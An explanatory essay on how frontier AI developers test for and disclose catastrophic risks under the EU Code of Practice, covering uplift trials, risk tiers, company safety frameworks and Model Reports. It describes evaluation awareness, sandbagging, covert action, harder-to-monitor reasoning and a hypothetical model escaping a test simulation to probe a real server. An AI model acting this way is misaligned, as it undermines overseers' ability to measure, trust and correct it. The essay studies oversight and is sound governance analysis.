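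Anthropic's November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a different exercise, which tested teams of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These time estimates are weaker evidence than results from a control group, but the exercise did include experts, whom the trial by Hong and colleagues left out.

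### From test results to a probability

The Code uses the term "risk modelling" for working out how a model could lead to harm. The developer breaks the scenario into steps, decides where the model would help, and combines the evidence into an estimate. The trial's figure of 1.4 shows how much can go wrong in combining the evidence.

Suppose that an attack has five steps and that a model makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely. The combined effect is

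1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4.

The attack as a whole becomes 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Using the ends of the interval instead of 1.4 gives 0.74^5 ≈ 0.2 and 2.62^5 ≈ 120, so the evidence is consistent with a model that cuts an attacker's chance of success by about four-fifths or one that multiplies it by more than 100.

This calculation assumes that getting through one step doesn't change the chance of getting through the next. It also assumes the same error at every step, so if 1.4 is too low for one, it is too low by the same factor for all five. If the errors were unrelated, some would cancel out and the range would shrink to roughly 1.3 to 22. The errors are probably partly related, because all the figures come from one group of novices using the same models. They are unlikely to be the same at every step, because the models helped more with some tasks than with others.

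The trial's results suggest that simple multiplication exaggerates the combined effect. For the three core tasks, multiplication would give 1.4^3 ≈ 2.7, whereas Hong and colleagues' statistical model gave an effect of 1.32 on completing all three, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. One reason may be that the same able people succeed at several tasks, with or without AI. Success rates also cannot exceed 100%, so an AI model can make someone 2.62 times as likely to complete a step only if their chance of doing it alone was at most 38%. The figure of 120 can therefore apply only to people who would complete the whole attack less than 1% of the time unaided.

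Even with a precise multiplier, a developer could not estimate risk without also knowing how many people will try and how often they would succeed without help. In an invented example, 100 groups attempt an attack over ten years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, so the expected number of successes is 0.01. A multiplier of 5.4 raises that to about 0.05, but the trial's full range of multipliers gives anything from 0.002 to 1.2, or from almost no chance of a successful attack to more than one expected per decade. A company that concludes from the trial that its model adds no meaningful risk and a critic who concludes that disaster is likely are both relying on only part of that range.

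Perhaps for this reason, the Code doesn't require numbers. A company may express its estimate as a word such as "moderate", as a grid of probability and impact, or as a range of percentages and euros. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers to a separate risk report for the reasoning. A word avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it whether the company means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. thezvi thinks such marginal calls are "ultimately" a "function of vibes". As he sees it, the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement, and most of these judgements have been good.

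### Monitoring after release

After release, developers can gather evidence that tests could not produce, because millions of people use the model in ways its testers did not imagine. The Code's suggestions include collecting complaints, paying people who report flaws, searching forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download loses much of this evidence, since it can't see what people do with the model on their own computers.

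A company should revise its risk estimates as it learns more, and sometimes it does. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported being less certain of its risk assessment after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The models caused those incidents during testing, so a company that monitored only customer use would have missed them.

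### Why a reassuring result can mislead

A model that completes a difficult attack in a sound test has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may also have it, because the testers may not have brought it out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, even though the tests may not elicit its full capabilities. AISI similarly described its Zero Energy results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

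Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but two did. Testers call a test saturated when models score close to its maximum. A saturated test can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, so a large improvement may look like no change.

This may have happened when OpenAI tested its o3 model in 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined a virology test in which OpenAI had asked for one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's creators recommended a harder format, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. When they ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress on a dangerous skill, even though o3 had improved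 on o1.

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this problem is harder to fix. Researchers call it evaluation awareness, though the term needn't imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), for example, claims only that models' behaviour depends on the context in which it is measured. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, its test results are a less reliable guide to how it behaves in use. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

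The usual measure of evaluation awareness is how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that Anthropic found such remarks in about 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The percentages come from different tests, so they don't show a trend.

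A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of spoken awareness does not necessarily mean that the model rarely recognises tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved on its measure of spoken awareness, but added that other analysis had confounded this result, because the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that system cards typically rely on the spoken rate. It also cites research in which frontier models, when asked directly, distinguished transcripts of tests from those of real use at rates well above chance.

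It is less clear how far this awareness distorts results. After Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model to act covertly less often, it did so, but it also became more aware of its situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests. In their experiments, adding or removing remarks about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites a 2026 experiment on publicly downloadable models in which such changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. So evaluators can't simply subtract the share of transcripts that mention a test from a safety score, but they can use it to see where a reassuring score needs support from other evidence.

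*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. More realistic tests should reduce this problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how easily models recognise a particular benchmark as a test. Developers could use it to find and replace the benchmarks that models recognise most easily, though better models may learn to recognise the replacements.

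Sandbagging is harder to establish, because a model that deliberately underperforms can get the same low score as one that lacks the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than earlier models on some of OpenAI's biology tests, and thezvi worried about sandbagging. SecureBio's separate tests also found mixed changes in the model's biological abilities, with no distinct jump. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but the model could have deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests if it recognised them as tests.

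### What evaluation reports leave out

Outsiders can look for these problems only if the developer describes its tests in enough detail. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. To meet the standard, a developer explains which danger the test is relevant to, gives a sample question, and describes the scoring, the model version and how testers elicited the model's capabilities. The developer also compares the model with human experts and states what result would have changed its conclusion.

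Reed and colleagues then checked three reports from spring 2025 against the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these partly because they were among the most detailed available. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another 8. None met the remaining 7, which included giving a sample question, full details of the elicitation, and a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusion. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had helped write the standard, which came out after the three reports. The companies had a chance to dispute the findings before publication.

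The omissions make it hard to tell a weak test from a strong one. Readers need details of the elicitation to tell whether a low score reflects the model or a lack of effort by the testers, and a sample question to judge how closely the test resembles the danger. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

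Fuller reports would not necessarily mean better tests. McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers only reporting, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for a common way to present test results, warns that developers could pass off complete paperwork as proof of rigour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found the quality of companies' reporting had fallen over time, and adds that system cards often give little detail on how outside testers worked.

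*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay from June 2026, argues that some of the card's reassurances go further than the evidence supports, partly because Anthropic used AI models very similar to Opus 4.8 to judge its behaviour. The essay does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Thezvi, reviewing the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would reach it.

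## How developers decide that a risk is acceptable

Deciding whether to release a model requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, even if the tests are perfect. Under the Code, the company makes that judgment. Commitment 4 requires it to set limits in advance and to hold a model back if the risk exceeds them, but the Code does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

### The decision step in the Code

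A company sets most of its limits as risk tiers. A tier is a level, defined mainly by what a model can do, at which certain safeguards become necessary. The European Commission's published text requires tiers to be measurable. It also requires at least one tier for each risk that the model has not reached, so that there is always a further limit. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It may use other criteria for a risk that tiers don't suit, but not for the four risks that the Code specifies.

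METR's sample framework gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches its cyber tier when it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company would have to secure such a model against most thieves before developing it. Before release, it would also have to check the identity of customers who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be enough.

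The company then applies its tiers with a safety margin, which allows for errors in testing, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. Suppose a model solves half of the challenges that take an expert three hours, well short of METR's eight hours. If better tools would double the three hours, and six months of improvements would increase it by another 50%, the adjusted figure is 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 hours. A company that applied this margin would treat the model as having already reached the tier.

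The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", and a more exact rule has proved hard to follow. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the scale of the models it tested and the scale at which models might become dangerous. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged on its policy page that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its techniques (Anthropic, 2026). It replaced the number with informal estimates.

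If the company judges the risk acceptable, it may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model. If not, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A company that goes ahead must justify its decision in the Model Report, the detailed risk report it gives the AI Office. The justification includes the size of the safety margin, the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold, and any influence outsiders had on the decision.

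### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, pairs each threshold with the company's own plans and with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and that one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones.

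| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known weapons; replacing the rare experts whom a team would need for novel ones | High: help for novices in making known weapons. Critical: help for experts in making dangerous new ones |
| Cyber | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
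| AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research |
| What follows | Planned safeguards for each threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group |
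| Room to change or waive | The board can amend the policy; no unconditional promise to pause | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and adds harmful manipulation. It sets "critical capability levels" for each. When a model reaches one, an internal governance body must judge the case for the model's safety adequate before general release. For AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. The levels are described in terms of help from a model that would add to expected harm on a severe scale, so deciding whether a model has reached one takes more judgement than applying METR's eight-hour test. The company can revise its framework, and it said in an earlier version that its adoption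 of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

None of the three companies gives the final decision to an outsider. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but management doesn't have to follow them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's models with its rivals' models.

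OpenAI's waiver also concerns rivals, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported when the framework came out. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check beforehand that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. These are real constraints, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them.

Each framework also omits a risk for which the Code requires tiers. Anthropic's has no threshold for cyber offence, and OpenAI's has none for manipulation. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, but in 2025 the company moved it to other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called the argument for this "entirely unpersuasive". Both companies signed the Code, so they need tiers for the missing risks somewhere. Anthropic states that it handles legal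 requirements beyond its policy in separate documents, so a company's best-known framework may not contain all its tiers.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that recent tests of the unreleased Astra had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on those results and the views of experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and released it with restricted cyber features.

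Even the measured test scores depended on a choice about how to count refusals. Astra sometimes refused a task, and a refusal doesn't show whether it could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in a test of the model's capabilities. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 20 scores 80% if refusals count as successes, 75% if testers leave them out and 60% if they count as failures. OpenAI's choice was the cautious one, since it risks overstating the model's ability rather than understating it.

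To move from the scores to the Critical level, OpenAI also had to make a judgement about the burden of proof. In August it considered it serious enough to announce that it could not rule out that Astra could do everything in its definition of Critical, though it did not claim to have shown this. That approach provides a safety margin, and a company that wanted to avoid the label could have waited for firmer evidence.

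OpenAI had to decide separately whether to release Astra. A tier describes what a model could do without its safeguards, so a model at the Critical level can still pose an acceptable risk if the safeguards hold. It was harder to establish that Astra's safeguards would hold than it had been for earlier models. According to Martino Lena, the system card reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released it anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. It stated that it would not accept a further loss of monitorability, though no score could show that the limit belonged at exactly that point.

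OpenAI was also still deciding how to treat models with Critical capabilities when it already had one to sell. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, criticized the company for not yet having worked out how it would respond to such capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The expense suggests that OpenAI took the Critical level seriously.

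### Claude Opus 5.5 and the biological thresholds

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5 in September depended on two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2, the threshold for novel ones.

A model reaches CB-2 when a well-resourced team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, working on a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It compares this team with one whose AI help is limited to the best models of 2023.

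Nobody can test this directly, because the test would be an attempt to build the weapon. Anthropic has to rely on substitutes, such as the exercise with expert teams described earlier, in which graders estimated how much time the model had saved. Anthropic must then judge whether saving a team some days amounts to replacing a world-leading specialist, and two careful reviewers could disagree about that.

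The result mattered less than the definitions suggest. At CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve the safeguards it already uses, which include filters for dangerous requests, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and protection against theft. At CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It recommends that the industry go much further, with safeguards and security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

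Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, four months before applying it to Opus 5.5. The company explained that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. That may be right, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

### Safety cases

Thresholds for AI research have been even harder to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model had not crossed the threshold then in force. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

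The threshold is now more exact, though perhaps no easier to apply. If AI systems normally become nine times more capable a year, measured by the computing power and efficiency that go into them, doubling the pace would make them 81 times (9 × 9) more capable in a year. Anthropic would also need to think it plausible that automation had caused much of the doubling. Since July 2026, the policy has specified that steady or slowing overall progress doesn't cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend may continue in that case. A company could therefore come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing this part of the threshold.

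A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It helps developers justify a decision when no single test can settle it. The developer breaks the conclusion into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so a critic can challenge a specific step.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, bases its argument about misalignment on eight main claims. The third is that hidden, severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim. Two of them, based on experience with earlier models and on the company's alignment tests, support the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, about how training can produce it, support only "somewhat unlikely".

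Four modest arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned in this way, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each argument divides those odds by 3. Together, the four arguments would divide the odds by 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), to 1 to 324, or a chance of about 0.3%. If all four depended on the same assumption, they would count as little more than one argument, and the chance would be nearly 8%.

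Whether the arguments are independent therefore matters as much as how strong each one is. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, its alignment tests and its experience with earlier models could both be misleading for the same reason.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a firmer rule that did not depend on what other companies did. The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic could not put the full safeguards in place at once, it could use interim measures.

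Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the unconditional commitment. The company argued, as it does in the current version, that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

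Anthropic still promises in the policy to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is probably when Anthropic would lose the most by pausing and when a pause would be most needed. The promises also don't apply to a model that crosses only CB-2. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

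Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the old rule as a promise. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. This doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about competition, but it affects how much weight outsiders should give its next commitment.

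The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, took a more favourable view. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also welcomes the new risk reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

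The Roadmap produces results that people can check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company aimed to find weaknesses in its biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them, and to do so by January 2027. Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' findings. But it chose the goal, assessed its own success and can change its goals, so the Roadmap is a weaker constraint than a rule against release.

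The new policy also makes a breach harder to identify. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. Outsiders could understand those failures because the old rules were specific, but they would find it much harder to show that an argument wasn't "strong" enough for the new policy.

Events since then don't settle whether the old pledge would have made a difference. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet higher safety and security standards. So the company can still slow down without an unconditional rule, at least for a few weeks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that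 Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing.

As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic still has to hold back any model whose risks it judges unacceptable, whatever its rivals do. It could argue that a model is acceptable because it adds little to the danger from competing models. The Code doesn't clearly rule out this argument, although it requires the company to justify the risks from its own model. If the AI Office accepted the argument, each company could cite the others' models to justify its own, and none would have to hold back.

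### Who is responsible inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code divides responsibility for systemic risk among four roles, to make it harder for people who want a release to approve it unchallenged. A signatory can allocate them in its own way, but the Code presumes that it complies if it follows this model:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
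- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** an executive with no responsibility for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, helps them and checks their work.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the system works.

For a new model, the head of research might be responsible for the risk and propose a release. The chief risk officer would challenge the assessment, the auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework, and the board committee would oversee them all. Each needs enough staff, money, computing power and information to do the job. The Code adds that in a healthy risk culture, staff can challenge decisions and the company does not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities.

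The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because it finds the greatest need for clarification there. It interprets the text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a detailed checklist.

Anthropic's arrangements show why the division between making risk decisions and monitoring them can be unclear. Its Responsible Scaling Officer helps to do both, by approving decisions about models, overseeing and interpreting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and receiving reports that someone has broken it. As checks, staff can report to another executive, a board member can receive complaints about the officer, and an outside firm reviews compliance about once a year. But the firm reviews procedure, so it could find that Anthropic had followed every step and still miss a bad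 judgement about risk.

### Who should draw the line

Developers choose the limits by which others judge them, and this is the strongest reason to distrust the system. A company can set a risk tier high, interpret it generously or rewrite it as a model approaches it. Martino Lena argues that the Code requires companies to justify their criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. Many smaller choices, such as how to score a refusal, can be mistaken for purely technical details.

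A common reply is that regulators don't know enough to do better. The Code's chairs warned in 2025 that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few, and no one assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people. A limit set by an understaffed office could soon become obsolete, or push companies to prepare for a test that no longer measures the danger. Martino Lena also thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed standards.

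Regulators depend on developers to tell them what a model can do, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question, and building the model gives a company no special authority to answer it. A legislature could set the limit, for example at one chance in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to an attack killing more than 50 people.

A numerical limit would still leave the company some discretion. The range of possible effects in the laboratory trial with novices was so wide that a company could meet almost any limit by choosing a favourable estimate. Someone outside the company would also have to judge the estimate.

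Martino Lena proposes a more modest change. The AI Office would publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such choices, and companies would explain their decision at each. The AI Office could then see that one company counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, and ask why. This would make an unusually lax choice easier to spot, but would not alone stop a company from making it.

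Anthropic favours giving outsiders more power. Its policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation. Mathur reports that these principles would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of a model if they found its risks unacceptable. Such a law would answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, because its American rivals would face the same rule.

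The threshold for using such a power would matter as much as the power itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that a draft bill the company had shared with Congress seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy. Amodei replied by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model.

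## What the public, regulators and investors are given at release

When a company decides that a model is safe enough to release, it has to explain the decision to several audiences. Under the Code, the AI Office gets a detailed confidential report. The public usually gets a system card, and SB 53 now determines some of what the largest developers must publish. A company selling shares also has to describe its risks to investors. A test result that takes up many pages in one of these documents may get only a sentence in another, or the company may legally leave it out.

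### The contents of the Model Report

A signatory of the Code prepares a Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. One report can cover several models if readers couldn't understand one without the others, and smaller companies may give less detail. Commitment 7 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the report's contents.

The company first describes how it trained the model, what the model can do and how it differs from the company's other models. It also explains how people use the model or are likely to use it, including to build and check other AI models. It attaches the principles the model should follow, the subjects on which the model should refuse to help, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything).

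Next, the company gives its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which they would no longer hold. It then has to supply the evidence, and here the Code asks for far more than SB 53 does. The company must include all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, it reports:

- what the tasks were, and how testers ran and scored them;
- how testers elicited the model's full ability;
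- how the scores compare with human scores, where those exist, and across different versions and test settings;
- at least five random samples of what the model received and what it produced.

A Model Report should therefore contain much of what Reed and colleagues found missing from companies' public reports, and the AI Office should be able to judge tests that outside readers can't.

The samples have to be random because a company could otherwise choose flattering ones. But if a model does something dangerous in 2% of its attempts, five random samples have only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would take about 150 samples. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to add any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can also ask for a larger random sample, but this will help only if it has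 people to read the transcripts.

The company must also compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, which shows how much depends on the safeguards. It must describe the safeguards' limitations as well. One example in the Code is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to spot later. A separate part of the report covers security, including which kinds of thief the company is trying to keep out.

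If independent external evaluators tested the model, the company explains why it chose them and attaches any reports they have made available. The evaluators keep control over publication, and the company doesn't have to endorse their findings. If no external evaluator took part, the company has to justify that.

Some of the most commercially sensitive material concerns the future. The company outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. It also reports discoveries that could change the wider risks from AI, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. The Code's chairs expected the AI Office to gain "unique insights" from this information, and few if any other government bodies seem to receive as much routinely.

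The word "relevant" is the weak point, because a company may leave out a result if it considers the test badly designed or the risk not systemic. The AI Office would then have to suspect that the test existed before it could ask for the result.

### When the AI Office receives it

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. If the report arrives on the day of release, customers can start using the model before officials have read it.

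The company can redact text only where national security laws that apply to it require this. The Code doesn't limit this exception to European laws, so an American developer could presumably black out a passage about nuclear weapons if US law required it. The company can't redact trade secrets from this version, but the AI Act obliges officials to protect them.

If the AI Office considers that a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk landscape, but not necessarily the evaluation results. For a model released on Monday 2 November 2026, the full report could arrive as late as 23 November. For those three weeks, the model would be on sale while the AI Office might have the company's argument for safety without most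 of the evidence. The delay makes launches easier to schedule, but officials have the most reason to want the evidence during that period.

After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code's examples include new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and a better testing method. If the company deliberately changes the model enough to need an update, it must finish the new assessment and the update before selling the changed version. It normally has five business days after confirming an update to pass it on, although it can also use the 15-day delay here.

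For its most capable models, a company must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model on every identified risk. Leading developers may seldom reach the six-month deadline. Anthropic, for example, published a card for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and one for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

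### What the company must publish

The Code requires much less disclosure to the public. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory may remove details that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

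How often this condition applies depends on whose assessment counts. It seems better to me to count anyone who could use a summary to reduce the risk, which also fits the Code's stated aim of mitigating risk. A hospital's security staff, for example, would find it useful to know that a new model can break into networks like theirs, because they can patch the hospital's computers and the AI Office can't. A company could argue for a narrower reading, in which nobody else needs a summary because the AI Office already has the full report, and the company makes the first decision.

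The version of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They can put all of this in a system card.

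A developer may redact what it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the redaction was justified.

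This protection is limited because the act requires only summaries from large developers. A company has to explain any text it redacts, but not information it leaves out of the summary. The main safeguard against selective summaries is the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### One test result, five readers

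A hypothetical example shows how much detail each reader would lose. A company tests a new model on a simulated hospital network. With safeguards off, the model takes over the network and disables the backups in 12 of 20 attempts; its predecessor did so once. With safeguards on, the new model succeeds once. During one attempt, a set-up error lets the model out of the simulation, and it probes a real company's server.

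The Model Report would contain all these numbers, the tools and time the model had, and sample transcripts. The company would have to include the transcript of the one attempt in which the model got out, because it clearly helps in understanding a risk. Five transcripts chosen at random from the 20 attempts without safeguards would have a 25% chance of including it. If the company used the 15-day delay, it might explain in its interim report only that the safeguards made the cyber risk acceptable, and that this would no longer hold if someone found a reliable way around them.

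In the public summary, the company might write that the model is much better than its predecessor at attacking simulated networks and that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A summary under SB 53 could be similar. The company would probably not have to publish the "12 of 20" figure, and it might omit the escape by treating it as a fault in the test. But if it claimed that the model had stayed inside the simulation, it would risk violating the ban on false statements. Separate rules determine whether it must report the escape as an incident.

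A business customer, such as a firm building appointment software for hospitals, would get somewhat different information. The AI Act requires the developer to give such firms documentation that helps them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Most of the items the Act lists are practical, such as the licence and the types of input the model accepts. The customer could ask for more in its contract, and a large one might get it.

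| Reader | Main source | What the reader would learn, at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
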